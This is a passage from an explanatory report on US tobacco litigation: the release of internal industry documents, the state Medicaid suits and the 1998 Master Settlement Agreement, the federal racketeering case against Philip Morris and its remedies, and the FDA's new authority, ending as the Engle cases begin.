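Industry lawyers had long known that such papers could hurt the companies in court. In 1970 David Hardy of Shook, Hardy & Bacon warned Brown & Williamson that evidence of its "actual knowledge" that smoking was dangerous would go far towards proving a smoker's case and could justify punitive damages. He expected the effect on a judge and jury to be "devastating".

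Without the companies' internal documents, a trial was mostly about what the smoker had heard about the risks and why she kept smoking. The documents let jurors also consider what the company knew in those years and what it told her. A smoker who had read worrying newspaper articles still knew less than a company whose own scientists accepted the link between smoking and disease. The company's knowledge also mattered to claims of fraud and failure to warn.

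The documents also made the companies' public position harder to maintain. At the Minnesota trial, Philip Morris's chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, testified that everybody in the world believed smoking caused disease, but when asked whether he believed it, he said he didn't know.

Publishing the documents also saved plaintiffs money. In earlier cases the companies had obtained confidentiality orders that stopped lawyers from sharing what they found, so each new plaintiff had to start again. After publication, a lawyer working alone could begin with the files that Minnesota had spent nearly four years getting from the companies.

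The documents' effect on the outcomes of lawsuits is hard to measure. The companies settled with Minnesota for about $6.6 billion in May 1998, just before the jury was due to begin deliberating and only a month after the 39,000 disputed documents became available. Across trials from 1995 to 2005, plaintiffs still lost more often than they won. An individual smoker had to prove that the company's conduct had harmed her, and a memo she had never seen was not enough to prove that.

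### Objections to the documents

PBS reports that Brown & Williamson said the leaked papers were stolen. Williams did take confidential papers from a law firm's client, and clients must be able to trust the people who handle their files. But the case against the industry does not depend on his copies, because Brown & Williamson later handed over a thousand times as many pages under court orders. The leak may have helped Minnesota's lawyers decide what to ask for.

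The companies also accused Minnesota of choosing incriminating papers about nicotine and ignoring ones that helped the defence. Anyone who quotes a few memos from 35 million pages is open to this charge, and one employee's opinion is not necessarily company policy. Gehan answered that the companies had neither disputed the papers' contents nor produced others from their own files to show that the selection was unrepresentative. This is a good reply, because the companies were in the best position to find any missing context.

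Readers who know that smoking causes cancer may also mistake an early suspicion for settled knowledge. In a 1953 survey for RJ Reynolds, Claude Teague found that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between smoking and lung cancer, but he was reviewing research by others, not reporting a secret discovery. Ciresi and colleagues acknowledge that Rodgman's reports from the 1950s look fairly innocuous today, but stress that he wrote them while the dangers were still in dispute.

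The objection is weaker for later documents. In 1962 Rodgman called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". In 1983 RJ Reynolds still called the link between smoking and lung cancer "an open controversy" in its advertisements.

### The archive today

Minnesota's settlement required the companies to put their documents in two public depositories, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England. The national settlement later that year also made them publish documents online. After a federal court found in 2006 that the largest companies had broken racketeering law, they had to keep releasing documents from smoking and health lawsuits until 2021.

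UCSF's collection began with the 1,381 documents in the Brown & Williamson set. In May 2025, the whole library held 24,182,266 documents and more than 136 million pages, according to Glantz (2025) in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*. About 20 million of the documents concern tobacco, Glantz writes in *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*. Others come from industries such as opioids and firearms.

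Researchers and journalists still use the library. UCSF Library counted 20 academic articles published in 2025 that cited its documents. Glantz (2024) describes how the news site STAT used documents from the e-cigarette maker Juul to report that two professors who defended vaping had not disclosed their ties to the company. Several journals then published clarifications.

The collection has gaps because companies still withhold some papers as privileged and destroyed others. *Decades of Deceit* describes a 1986 meeting at which BAT officials and lawyers prepared for possible lawsuits. The chairman did not want BAT to be seen adopting a destruction policy only once litigation had become a real prospect. The group therefore decided against a formal policy and agreed on a "spring clean" of loose papers, which could include destroying earlier drafts.

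## The state Medicaid suits and the 1998 settlement

Rose Cipollone's own choices had defeated most of her family's case. In May 1994 Mississippi tried to avoid that problem by suing the cigarette makers over the state's losses instead of a smoker's. State and federal governments share the cost of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Mississippi was spending about $100 million a year on smoking-related illness through Medicaid, its employees' insurance and state-funded hospitals. "The state of Mississippi didn't smoke cigarettes," said its attorney general, Mike Moore (quoted in Weinstein and Nelson 1996, *Untested Theory Becoming Tobacco Firms' Top Threat*).

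Moore had worked out the idea with three friends from law school. One of them, Richard Scruggs, had made a fortune from asbestos cases and flew Moore around the country in his jet to recruit other attorneys general. Mississippi's legislative leaders thought the suit was unrealistic and told Moore not to spend state money on it, according to Mississippi Today's *Tobacco lawsuit settled 25 years ago*. Private lawyers therefore took the financial risk. In most of the states that sued later, contracts promised the private lawyers a share of the winnings, typically 25%.

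### Mississippi's legal theories

Mississippi sued in a chancery court, where a judge decides the case without a jury. Such courts apply equity, a branch of law for situations in which an ordinary claim for damages would not give an adequate remedy. Moore and Charles Mikhail, a private lawyer for the state, argued that the ordinary route would have meant thousands of separate suits, one for each patient. In *State Recoupment Actions* (1996) they set out four claims:

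- **Unjust enrichment.** The state had paid medical bills that the companies should have paid, so it could ask for the money back.
- **Indemnity.** Someone who has to pay for a loss can shift it to whoever is mainly responsible. State law obliged Mississippi to pay for the care of poor patients, and it had no part in the dealings between them and the companies.
- **Public nuisance.** The companies had interfered with public health, and courts had often let governments recover the cost of cleaning up pollution.
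- **Protection of children.** The court should order the companies to stop marketing and selling cigarettes to minors.

In its suit, Minnesota also accused the cigarette makers of violating consumer protection law by deceiving customers and antitrust law by colluding to keep a safer cigarette off the market. Several later suits followed Minnesota's model.

The freedom-of-choice defence did not fit any of these claims well. Moore and Mikhail argue that the law holds injured people to their own choices for two reasons: to discourage carelessness and to stop them from profiting when they are partly to blame. Neither reason applies to a state trying to recover what it spent on someone else's illness.

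Nobody knew whether courts would accept the states' legal theories. David Bernick, a lawyer for Brown & Williamson, called the suits "a novel and extreme departure from well-established law". The Mississippi judge let the case go ahead in February 1995, but a West Virginia court ruled that its attorney general had no standing to bring the equitable claims. Mississippi's own governor, Kirk Fordice, tried to stop Moore's suit, and the state supreme court did not clear it for trial until 1997, as the Los Angeles Times' *Mississippi High Court Allows Suit Against Tobacco Firms* reported. All the state cases settled before a verdict, so the theories remain largely untested.

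*Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch 2010) raises a strong objection to the state suits. A manufacturer is not liable just because its product costs the government money, or car makers would have to pay for every road accident. The states still had to prove that the companies had behaved wrongfully and that this had caused people to smoke. Yet their damages claims assumed that nobody would have smoked if the companies had behaved properly. Some people would have smoked anyway, and the companies' deception did not cause the cost of treating them. To that extent, smokers' choices still affected how much the states could fairly claim.

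### The companies' answers

The companies wanted to question individual Medicaid patients about their diagnoses and their reasons for smoking, which would have turned one large case back into thousands of small ones. The states proposed using statistics instead. Their experts would compare the medical spending of smokers and nonsmokers in a national survey, then use data on smoking in each state to estimate how much of its Medicaid bill came from smoking. By August 1996 judges in Mississippi and Minnesota had allowed the companies to question only 20 patients.

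Industry lawyers also argued that the states had made money from cigarettes. States collected tobacco taxes, and smokers who died early needed less nursing care and collected less in pensions. Viscusi had estimated that each pack sold in the United States in 1995 added 58 cents to medical costs but saved $1.26 in pensions and 24 cents in nursing home care. Once he included fires, sick leave, life insurance and lost taxes on earnings, the net saving was 32 cents a pack.

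Moore and Mikhail called this argument "ghoulish". Viscusi and Hersch write that Mississippi attacked it before the companies had made it, but Weinstein and Nelson reported in 1996 that industry lawyers were using it in pretrial hearings. The argument has some merit as accounting, because early deaths do reduce some public spending. It is weaker as an answer to the suits, because the states sought repayment of particular medical bills, not compensation for smoking's overall effect on their budgets. It also required companies that denied that smoking caused disease to take credit for savings from the deaths it caused.

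### Why the Castano class failed

Two months before Mississippi sued, lawyers had filed Castano v. American Tobacco, named after Dianne Castano, a smoker's widow. They wanted to represent every nicotine-dependent person in the country who had smoked the defendants' cigarettes since 1943. They alleged that addiction itself was the injury. A federal judge in Louisiana agreed to let one jury decide whether the companies had known that nicotine was addictive, hidden it and acted to addict smokers. Later juries would decide matters that differed between smokers.

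A federal appeals court broke up the class on 23 May 1996, exactly two years after Mississippi filed its suit. In *Castano v. American Tobacco Co* (1996), Judge Jerry Smith objected that the trial judge had not worked out how to apply the laws of so many states. In South Carolina, for example, a smoker who had assumed the risk could recover nothing on a product claim, while in Colorado assuming the risk was only one factor in dividing the blame. The smokers also differed in what they had smoked, how long they had smoked it and what they knew about the dangers.

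Comparative fault was another problem. A later jury would have to hear about the company's conduct again to divide the blame between the company and a smoker, and it might then contradict the first jury. The US Constitution does not let one jury re-examine facts that another has decided.

Smith also worried about fairness to the companies. No American court had tried a claim for addiction as an injury, and he thought individual trials should come first. The prospect of a single verdict on millions of claims would put "insurmountable pressure" on a defendant to settle, even one that would probably win.

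A state avoided most of these difficulties because it was one plaintiff suing under one state's law over its own medical spending. It did not have to explain why any particular person had smoked. *Statewide Tobacco Class Actions* (Kearns, 1999) describes how classes of smokers from a single state faced the same obstacles as Castano, so differences between state laws were only part of that case's problem.

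But the state suits also relied on a new theory and put heavy pressure on the companies to settle. More than 40 states eventually sued, and the early ones each asked for at least hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies agreed to pay without having lost any of the state cases.

### From the failed 1997 deal to the Master Settlement Agreement

In June 1997 the companies and a group of attorneys general announced a national deal worth $368.5 billion. The companies would pay the states and accept limits on their marketing in return for protection from class actions and punitive damages. The attorneys general could not take away other people's right to sue, so the deal needed an act of Congress.

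Congress made the June deal more expensive for the companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Proposed Tobacco Settlement* estimated that the deal would work like a tax of about 62 cents a pack, and the Senate's bill like a tax of $1.10. Later drafts also left out the legal protections the companies wanted. The companies withdrew their support, and the bill failed in 1998.

Meanwhile, the companies settled separately with the four states whose cases were furthest advanced. The state amounts below come from Viscusi and Hersch:

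| Date | Agreement | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | National deal, which Congress did not pass | $368.5 billion |
| July 1997 | Mississippi | $3.6 billion |
| 1997 | Florida | $11.3 billion |
| 1998 | Texas | $15.3 billion |
| May 1998 | Minnesota | $6.6 billion |
| November 1998 | Master Settlement Agreement, 46 states | $206 billion over 25 years |

Mississippi received more in its settlement than it had asked for in court, which surprised the defence lawyers. The companies may have agreed to the amount because they still expected the national deal to pass. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Statement* on the settlement put the amount at $3.36 billion and explained that this was Mississippi's share of the national proposal.

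The four largest cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement on 23 November 1998 with the remaining 46 states, including Alabama, which had refused to sue. The $206 billion is spread over many years. *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement* (Cutler, Gruber and colleagues, 2000) valued the payments through 2025 at about $87 billion in then-current dollars. The payments continue after 2025 with no end date.

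The 1998 settlement did not need approval from Congress because it ended only the states' own claims. Smokers could still sue, alone or as a class, and seek punitive damages.

### What the companies agreed to

According to a summary by the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, the companies had to:

- stop aiming advertising at young people and stop using cartoon characters
- take down billboards and advertisements on public transport
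- stop paying for their brands to appear in films, television programmes and video games
- stop selling clothes and other goods with cigarette brand names
- limit themselves to one brand-name sponsorship a year, with none in team sports
- close the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and a similar body for research on indoor air
- stop misrepresenting the health effects of smoking or conspiring to suppress research
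- publish documents from smoking and health lawsuits on a searchable website for ten years
- pay $1.45 billion for public education and $250 million for a foundation to reduce youth smoking

The marketing limits left large gaps. The agreement set no specific limits on internet or direct-mail advertising, although states used the general ban on targeting young people to stop some magazine advertisements, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Outdoor and transit advertising had made up only 6.3% of the industry's advertising spending in 1996. After the settlement, the companies spent more on marketing, mostly on price discounts.

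### Who paid

The companies' yearly payments depend on how many cigarettes they sell. If sales fall, the payment falls by 98% of the percentage decline. Take a scheduled payment of $8 billion and a 10% fall in sales:

$8 billion × (1 − 0.98 × 10%) = $7.2 billion

Other adjustments also apply. Payments rise by at least 3% a year for inflation, for example.

Viscusi and Hersch argue that the 1998 settlement works like a cigarette tax, which they estimate at about 40 cents a pack, including the four separate state deals. Ordinary damages are a fixed sum for past harm, and a company cannot reduce them by selling less. Under the settlement, a company's earlier sales, which had caused the Medicaid costs, did not affect what it owed per pack.

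Smokers paid most of the settlement money. The companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack immediately after signing. From 1998 to 2000 prices rose by more than $1.10 a pack, and about half of the increase went to profits, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *On 20th Anniversary of State Tobacco Settlement*. The companies lost some sales, but people who were still smoking after 1998, many of them addicted, largely paid for the treatment of people who had smoked earlier. The states had argued that taxpayers should not pay for the companies' misconduct, and the settlement moved much of that cost onto the companies' customers.

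### The effect on smoking

The price increase was probably the most useful part of the settlement for public health. Cutler and colleagues, who had been expert witnesses for Massachusetts in its suit, used earlier research showing that a 10% rise in price reduced cigarette sales by about 4%. By that estimate, a 45-cent increase, roughly 20%, would reduce sales by 8%. With the new anti-smoking campaigns, they expected smoking to eventually fall by 11 to 13%. They assumed that the advertising limits would have no effect, because the companies could advertise elsewhere.

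Cigarette sales fell by about 6.5% in 1999. *Trends in the Cigarette Industry After the Master Settlement Agreement* (Capehart, 2001) found that higher prices had reduced consumption, though by less than people had expected.

Smoking has since fallen much further. The share of high school students who smoked dropped from 36.4% in 1997 to 15.7% in 2013, and nearly 10% of adults smoke today. Not all of this decline is due to the settlement. Adult smoking was already in long-term decline, and the average combined federal and state tax rose from 63 cents a pack in 1998 to $2.79 twenty years later. The foundation that the settlement created, now called Truth Initiative, claims in *The Master Settlement Agreement* that its anti-smoking campaign saved $174 for every dollar spent, but this is not an independent assessment.

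### How the states used the money

The agreement let states spend the money on anything. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits public spending for Congress, repeatedly surveyed the states about how they spent it. GAO's *Tobacco Settlement* (2007) found that from 2000 to 2005 they allocated 30% of the money to health care and about 23% to budget shortfalls. In fiscal year 2004, they allocated 44% to budget shortfalls.

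The states have spent little of the settlement money on preventing smoking. In fiscal year 2026 they will spend $728.6 million on prevention and on helping people quit, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. This is 3.4% of the $21.7 billion they will collect from the settlement and tobacco taxes, and less than a quarter of what the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. The states had sued to recover money that taxpayers had already spent on medical care, so it was reasonable to put some of the settlement into their general budgets. But they had also said they wanted to protect children, and most have put little money into that.

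Many states sold bonds to investors to get cash sooner than the yearly payments would provide it, and promised to repay them out of future settlement money. According to GAO, states raised $6.5 billion this way in 2003, slightly more than the $6.3 billion they received from the companies. GAO also found that by fiscal year 2005, states were using 24% of the money to repay such debts.

This gave the states a financial interest in cigarette sales. If people quit faster than expected, a state receives less, and the payments may not cover the bonds. Investors bore that risk on some bonds, while states also backed others with their own revenue. It is hard to tell whether the financial interest changed how states treated smoking. Their low spending on prevention would fit a wish to protect their income, but many also raised cigarette taxes, which reduce sales.

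### Judging the settlement

Critics think the settlement imposed regulation without the usual safeguards. Viscusi and Hersch point out that a small group of attorneys general negotiated it with the companies in secret. No legislature had authorised the new rules, and the public had no chance to comment on them. William Pryor, then Alabama's deputy attorney general, had advised against suing because he thought the suits were a way to raise taxes without a vote. If Alabama wanted a higher tobacco tax, he wrote, "the Legislature, not the judiciary, should do so".

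The settlement also protected the companies that signed it, which feared that rivals who had not signed would undercut them. It gave states a strong financial reason to pass laws charging those rivals about as much per pack as the signers paid. Even a company that entered the market after 1998 had to pay, although it could not have deceived anyone before then. It could get the money back after 25 years if it had done nothing wrong. States defended the requirement by arguing that without such a reserve, a small company could make quick profits and have nothing left when sick smokers sued.

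Evidence that the settlement reduced competition is mixed. Ciliberto and Kuminoff (2010), in *Public Policy and Market Competition*, studied the unexpectedly large price increases that followed and could not rule out collusion among the companies. They did not prove collusion, however, and their result assumes that the companies could foresee the future perfectly. In the working-paper version of *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, Viscusi and Hersch saw no clear change in industry concentration. In 2007, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that the settlement had created an illegal cartel.

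Luff defends the use of courts because Congress and the states had done little to regulate tobacco before the 1990s. But he estimates that all tobacco litigation makes the industry bear only about a twentieth of the costs that smoking imposes on society.

Cutler and colleagues view the settlement more favorably. They estimate that each dollar transferred to Massachusetts came with about $6 of benefit to society. Almost all of that benefit comes from longer lives, which they value at about $60 billion in the state by 2025, compared with $0.1 billion in lower Medicaid spending.

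This estimate depends partly on whether people smoke by free choice. Some economists argue that smokers have already weighed the risk to their health against the pleasure of smoking. If they have, a higher price takes away something they value, so their longer lives are not a clear gain. Cutler and colleagues reject this view because many people start young, misjudge how addictive cigarettes are and later regret it. Even if they cut the health benefits by 60% to allow for this view, $24 billion remains, six times what they expected Massachusetts to receive.

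The settlement's public health benefits were closely linked to its protection of large companies. The benefits came largely from higher prices, which those companies could charge more safely because their rivals had to pay too. Congress could have reduced smoking by the same amount with an ordinary tax, passed in public and with legislators controlling the revenue, but it had rejected a tobacco bill only months earlier.

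## United States v. Philip Morris on concealment and addiction

Because the states settled, none of their cases produced a ruling on whether the cigarette makers had conspired to deceive the public. The federal government sought one on 22 September 1999, when it sued nine manufacturers and two trade bodies, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute. Like the states, it also sought to recover medical spending. Judge Gladys Kessler dismissed the medical spending claims in 2000 but let two claims under federal racketeering law continue, according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

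Kessler heard the case without a jury in a trial that began in September 2004 and lasted nine months. The government could use the internal documents that earlier suits had made public. In August 2006 she ruled that the companies had been defrauding smokers for more than fifty years.

### What the government had to prove

Congress passed the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) in 1970, mainly to fight organised crime. The government can also use it in civil cases, in which nobody goes to prison. The D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), the appeal ruling that upheld most of Kessler's decision, explains what the government had to show:

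- The companies belonged to an "enterprise", a group with a common purpose that worked as a continuing unit. It did not have to be a formal organisation.
- Each company took part through a pattern of racketeering, meaning at least two illegal acts. In this case each act was a mailing or broadcast that advanced a scheme to defraud.
- The scheme relied on false or misleading statements about something that would matter to a reasonable buyer.
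- The people behind the statements intended to deceive.

The government alleged 148 racketeering acts, and Judge Kessler listed 108 that counted against the companies. These acts included press releases about smoking and health and letters about paying for research.

The government did not have to show that any smoker had believed the companies or bought cigarettes because of what they said. This removed most of the freedom-of-choice defence. The companies tried to revive it by arguing that everyone knew smoking was dangerous, so their denials could not have mattered to a reasonable person. The D.C. Circuit answered that the health effects of smoking obviously matter to someone deciding whether to buy cigarettes, even if that person does not believe the denials. The common-knowledge argument had worked in Cipollone because the claim there depended on what one smoker knew.

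Intent was harder to prove. The companies objected that Kessler had added up what different employees knew and treated the total as an intention to deceive. The appeals judges also doubted this reasoning. If one employee knows a fact and another denies it in good faith, neither has lied. But the judges found enough evidence of intent by individual executives. In 1971 Philip Morris's president, Joseph Cullman, denied on television that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies, contradicting what the company's head of research had told him two years earlier.

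### The Frank Statement and the "open question"

In 1953 the presidents of five cigarette companies met to discuss growing public concern about smoking, and together hired a public relations firm. They agreed that none would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than the others'. The firm's planning memo recorded that no company would claim a special filter or tobacco made its brand less likely to cause "you-know-what".

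Cigarette companies published their Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers in newspapers across the country on 4 January 1954. They promised research and took the position that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer and that scientists needed to do more work. They kept that position for more than forty years. Smokers who wanted to continue needed only a reason to wait for better evidence, so the companies did not have to persuade them that cigarettes were safe.

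Kessler found that the companies did not believe this themselves. William Farone, a scientist who worked at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he had never talked with a scientist there who said smoking didn't cause disease. The company had hired him in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, which he took as an admission that its existing ones were harmful. William Kloepfer, the Tobacco Institute's head of public relations, warned its president that the industry could be accused of using "false or misleading statements" to sell cigarettes.

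The companies' best reply concerned second-hand smoke. Kessler accepted that scientists had reached no consensus on its dangers before the Surgeon General's 1986 report, and the companies pointed to some scientists who still had doubts afterwards. A company should be free to take the minority side in a real scientific dispute. The D.C. Circuit answered that fraud depends on what the speaker knows, not on what most scientists think. After a 1981 study linked second-hand smoke to lung cancer, the Tobacco Institute claimed in advertisements and press releases that the study contained a statistical error. According to the industry's own consultants, the institute knew there was no error and the study was correct.

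Some concealment continued during the lawsuit. Kessler found that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers had violated her order to preserve documents. She barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million.

### Denying that nicotine is addictive

In April 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. This became the industry's best-known denial, but Judge Kessler did not count testimony to Congress as racketeering, because the First Amendment protects attempts to influence the government. The appeals court did not decide whether she was right.

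The judge's finding relied on other statements. A 1982 Tobacco Institute press release compared people's attachment to smoking with their attachment to tennis, jogging, candy and hamburgers. In 1997 Philip Morris's chief executive, testifying in a lawsuit, likened cigarettes to Gummi Bears, which he said he disliked going without but was not addicted to. Yet in 1974 a Philip Morris scientist had told the company's president that habit did not adequately explain smoking, and in 1985 its top managers learned that most smokers wished they did not smoke.

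The companies replied that the disagreement was about the word "addiction." They had a point, because its scientific meaning had changed. The Surgeon General's 1964 report had called smoking a habit, not an addiction, and the office did not call nicotine addictive until 1988. Someone using the older definition could have denied that smoking was addictive without lying.

Judge Kessler found that the companies had also misled people about how hard it was to quit. In 1988 the Tobacco Institute compared the feelings of people who stopped smoking to the frustration of giving up "any desired habit". Industry representatives had also testified that nicotine caused neither addiction nor dependence, so the ambiguity of the word "addiction" did not help them. In October 1999, three weeks after the government sued, Philip Morris publicly accepted that smoking was addictive.

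### How a cigarette delivers nicotine

Nicotine from inhaled smoke reaches the brain in well under a minute. It attaches to receptors for acetylcholine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal each other. The brain then releases dopamine, which makes a person more likely to repeat whatever led to it. The brain adapts to regular doses, and when the nicotine level falls, the smoker becomes restless and irritable and finds it hard to concentrate. Another cigarette relieves those feelings. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day and takes ten puffs from each gets 200 small doses, and so has many chances to learn the habit.

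A cigarette maker can influence the dose in several ways:

- **The blend.** Varieties of tobacco contain different amounts of nicotine, as do leaves from different parts of the plant, so the maker can raise or lower the nicotine by changing the mixture.
- **Ammonia.** In acidic smoke, most nicotine molecules carry an electric charge. Ammonia compounds can make the smoke less acidic, which turns more of the nicotine into an uncharged form, called free-base nicotine, that passes more easily through the body's membranes. Scientists disagree about how much this matters in practice, since the lungs absorb most inhaled nicotine anyway. Cigarette makers have said that they use ammonia for flavour and processing.
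- **Filter ventilation.** Tiny holes in the filter let in air, which dilutes the smoke in each puff. More porous cigarette paper has a similar effect.

Kessler found that the companies had designed cigarettes to provide enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction, while denying that they controlled nicotine levels. A 1991 RJ Reynolds research report contains the statement "We are basically in the nicotine business." Plaintiffs later made similar allegations about the design of social media.

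However, the government failed to prove that the companies had deliberately rejected feasible designs that could have made cigarettes less hazardous. Kessler therefore did not find a design defect, but she held the companies liable for lying about the design.

### "Light" cigarettes

The tar and nicotine ratings in cigarette advertisements came from a machine that took puffs of a fixed size at fixed intervals. Ventilation holes reduced what the machine collected, but smokers can respond to weaker smoke by taking bigger or more frequent puffs, holding the smoke in longer or smoking more cigarettes, which researchers call compensation. Smokers can also cover the holes with their fingers or lips.

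Suppose a machine measures 15 mg of tar and 1 mg of nicotine from a regular cigarette, and 9 mg of tar and 0.6 mg of nicotine from a light one. A smoker who is used to 1 mg of nicotine and compensates fully needs more smoke from the light cigarette:

1 mg ÷ 0.6 mg ≈ 1.67 times as much smoke

9 mg of tar × 1.67 ≈ 15 mg of tar

A smoker who compensates after switching to a weaker brand takes in as much tar as before. According to a 1978 BAT memo, most habitual smokers compensated, and those who switched to a weaker brand increased the tar they took from it. Farone testified that the industry understood compensation better than outside scientists did and that his supervisors tried to keep Philip Morris from acknowledging it in public.

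Kessler found that the companies nevertheless sold light cigarettes as a less harmful choice to smokers worried about their health or thinking of quitting. This is a particular problem for the freedom-of-choice defence, because the advertisements encouraged people who had taken the health warnings seriously to switch brands when they might have quit.

The companies compared light cigarettes to low-fat cookies, arguing that the label deceives nobody because everyone knows that eating more cookies means eating more fat. The D.C. Circuit rejected the comparison because smokers compensate largely without realising it, and can do so without smoking more cigarettes. Some light cigarettes also had higher tar ratings than regular cigarettes from the same company.

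Cigarette makers also argued in their defence that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had approved the labels. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in December 2008 in Altria v. Good, a case Maine smokers had brought against Philip Morris and its parent company, Altria, over light cigarettes. The FTC had allowed companies to publish the machine's measurements but had never approved the words "light" and "low tar".

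The court also held, by five votes to four, that the federal labelling law did not preempt the smokers' suit. Justice Stevens relied on his opinion in Cipollone, where he had reasoned that the duty not to deceive applies to every business and is not a rule "based on smoking and health". Justice Clarence Thomas dissented. He thought this distinction unworkable and would have barred any claim that imposed an obligation because of smoking's effects on health. The decision allowed the Maine case to continue but did not settle whether the smokers had been deceived.

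### Marketing to the young

Kessler also found that the companies had falsely denied marketing to young people. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes her conclusion that the companies wanted "an adequate supply of 'replacement smokers'" as older customers died, fell ill or quit. A 1981 Philip Morris report had described teenagers as potential future regular customers.

The appeal gives this finding less support than the others. The companies challenged it, but the judges declined to rule on it because none of Kessler's orders dealt specifically with youth marketing. The government had also defined young people as anyone under 21, although most states then allowed 18-year-olds to buy cigarettes. Companies could therefore legally advertise to some of that group, though they could not legally lie about doing so.

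### The free-speech defence

The companies argued that the First Amendment protected at least some of their statements because smoking was a subject of public debate. The D.C. Circuit replied that the First Amendment does not protect fraud, and added that the companies would have had a better argument if the falsehoods had not been deliberate.

Appeals courts normally accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. Philip Morris (2010) asked the Supreme Court to require an independent review of the evidence whenever a court punishes speech as fraud. The concern was reasonable because a single judge, Kessler, had decided the facts. The appeals judges wrote that they might not have reached all of her conclusions about the risk of future fraud. But the companies had not challenged many of her most damaging findings about what they knew. The Supreme Court declined to hear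 the case in 2010.

### Remedies and their limits

The government had hoped to make the companies surrender hundreds of billions of dollars in past profits. In February 2005, in the middle of the trial, the appeals court ruled this out because, in a case of this kind, RICO allows a judge only to "prevent and restrain" future violations. The government then asked for $130 billion over 25 years to help smokers quit, and later reduced its demands to $14.5 billion, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*.

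Kessler refused this as well, and the appeals court agreed. The government had argued that each new sale to someone who became addicted because of the fraud was a continuing effect of the fraud. The judges answered that selling cigarettes to an addicted smoker is not itself fraud. The companies therefore kept the profits and the customers. Their share prices rose to new highs after the 2006 decision, according to FindLaw's *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry*.

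To order any remedy, Kessler had to find that the companies were likely to commit fraud again. They argued that the Master Settlement Agreement already prevented it. The agreement required them to close their joint centre for research on indoor air, but two days after they signed it, Lorillard's general counsel asked the other companies about a plan to reinstate the centre. In 2000 Philip Morris started a research programme with the same offices, phone numbers and board as the centre. Kessler found no risk of further fraud from Liggett, which had left the conspiracy when it admitted the dangers of smoking and cooperated with the government.

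She ordered the other companies to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar", to keep publishing documents from lawsuits, and to give the government detailed marketing data. They also had to publish corrective statements about addiction, light cigarettes, nicotine control, second-hand smoke and the health effects of smoking. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that Philip Morris and Altria planned to appeal and said that neither the law nor the evidence supported the ruling.

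The arguments over the corrective statements lasted more than a decade:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Kessler ordered the statements |
| 2009 | The appeals court approved them if they were "purely factual and uncontroversial", but told her to reconsider the signs in shops because she had not considered the effect on shopkeepers |
| 2012 | Kessler chose the wording |
| 2015 | The appeals court removed an announcement that the companies had "deliberately deceived the American public" |
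| 2017 | It objected to wording about light cigarettes that implied past wrongdoing |
| November 2017 | The first newspaper and television statements appeared |
| October 2023 to June 2025 | About 200,000 shops had to display the signs, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* |

The Washington Legal Foundation supported the companies. Its *United States v. Philip Morris USA* argues that the government should not make businesses "brand themselves as liars". A correction can help future customers, whereas a forced confession mainly punishes the company. The appeals court did not rule on the constitutional argument in 2015, but the same distinction follows from RICO, which only allows remedies aimed at future violations.

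In *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2015), the D.C. Circuit kept the statement about addictive design. The final wording, reproduced by Stops With Me, names four companies that "intentionally designed cigarettes to make them more addictive". Smokers could therefore read that the companies did this on purpose, but not that a court had found they lied about it. In 2024, 37% of US adults reported seeing the signs in shops, and 54% of them trusted the information.

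### From defective product to wrongdoing

*Criminalizing Big Tobacco* (2013), a sociological study, argues that the campaign against the industry gradually moved away from the usual logic of product liability and took on features of criminal law. Some legal scholars use "crimtort" for this mixture, in which a civil case also punishes serious wrongdoing. The study combines a history of the campaign with an analysis of twenty years of media coverage.

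The racketeering suit fits this account well because it was about the executives' dishonesty, not any one smoker's decisions. Customers are harder to blame for a risk if the company has been lying to them about it.

The criminal language can also mislead, because Kessler did not convict anyone of a crime. Her ruling also did not compensate any smokers. Media coverage can show that people increasingly described the companies as wrongdoers, but not how much this changed the results of lawsuits. The companies' conduct also became easier to condemn because much more evidence of it became public in the same years.

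### The FDA gains authority over tobacco

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not authorized it to. Congress gave the agency that power in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which President Obama signed in June 2009, a month after the appeals court upheld Kessler's main findings.

Under the act, the FDA can review new tobacco products before they go on sale, require companies to disclose ingredients and set standards for how they make cigarettes. It can order them to reduce nicotine, though not to zero, and it cannot ban cigarettes altogether. The FDA can therefore regulate the addictive design that Kessler described but could not order the companies to change. The act also prohibits words such as "light" and "mild" unless the FDA has approved the claim.

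Philip Morris supported the law, but its main rivals opposed it, complaining that new limits on advertising would protect the market leader. Philip Morris and other companies then argued that Kessler's orders were unnecessary because FDA regulation removed any reasonable likelihood of further fraud. Courthouse News reported that the courts rejected this argument.

Federal labelling law had blocked part of the Cipollones' case, but the 2009 act gave the companies no new defence against smokers. Congress specified that the act does not affect anyone's liability under state product liability law.

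## The Engle cases and how juries divide fault

Judge Kessler's ruling gave smokers no money, so anyone who wanted compensation still had to sue under state law. By January 2008, about 9,300 claims from smokers and their families were pending in Florida, all stemming from a class action called Engle v. Liggett Group. Juries in these cases have often blamed both sides, and because they had to state the blame in percentages, their verdicts show how jurors divide responsibility for smoking.

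### The class action

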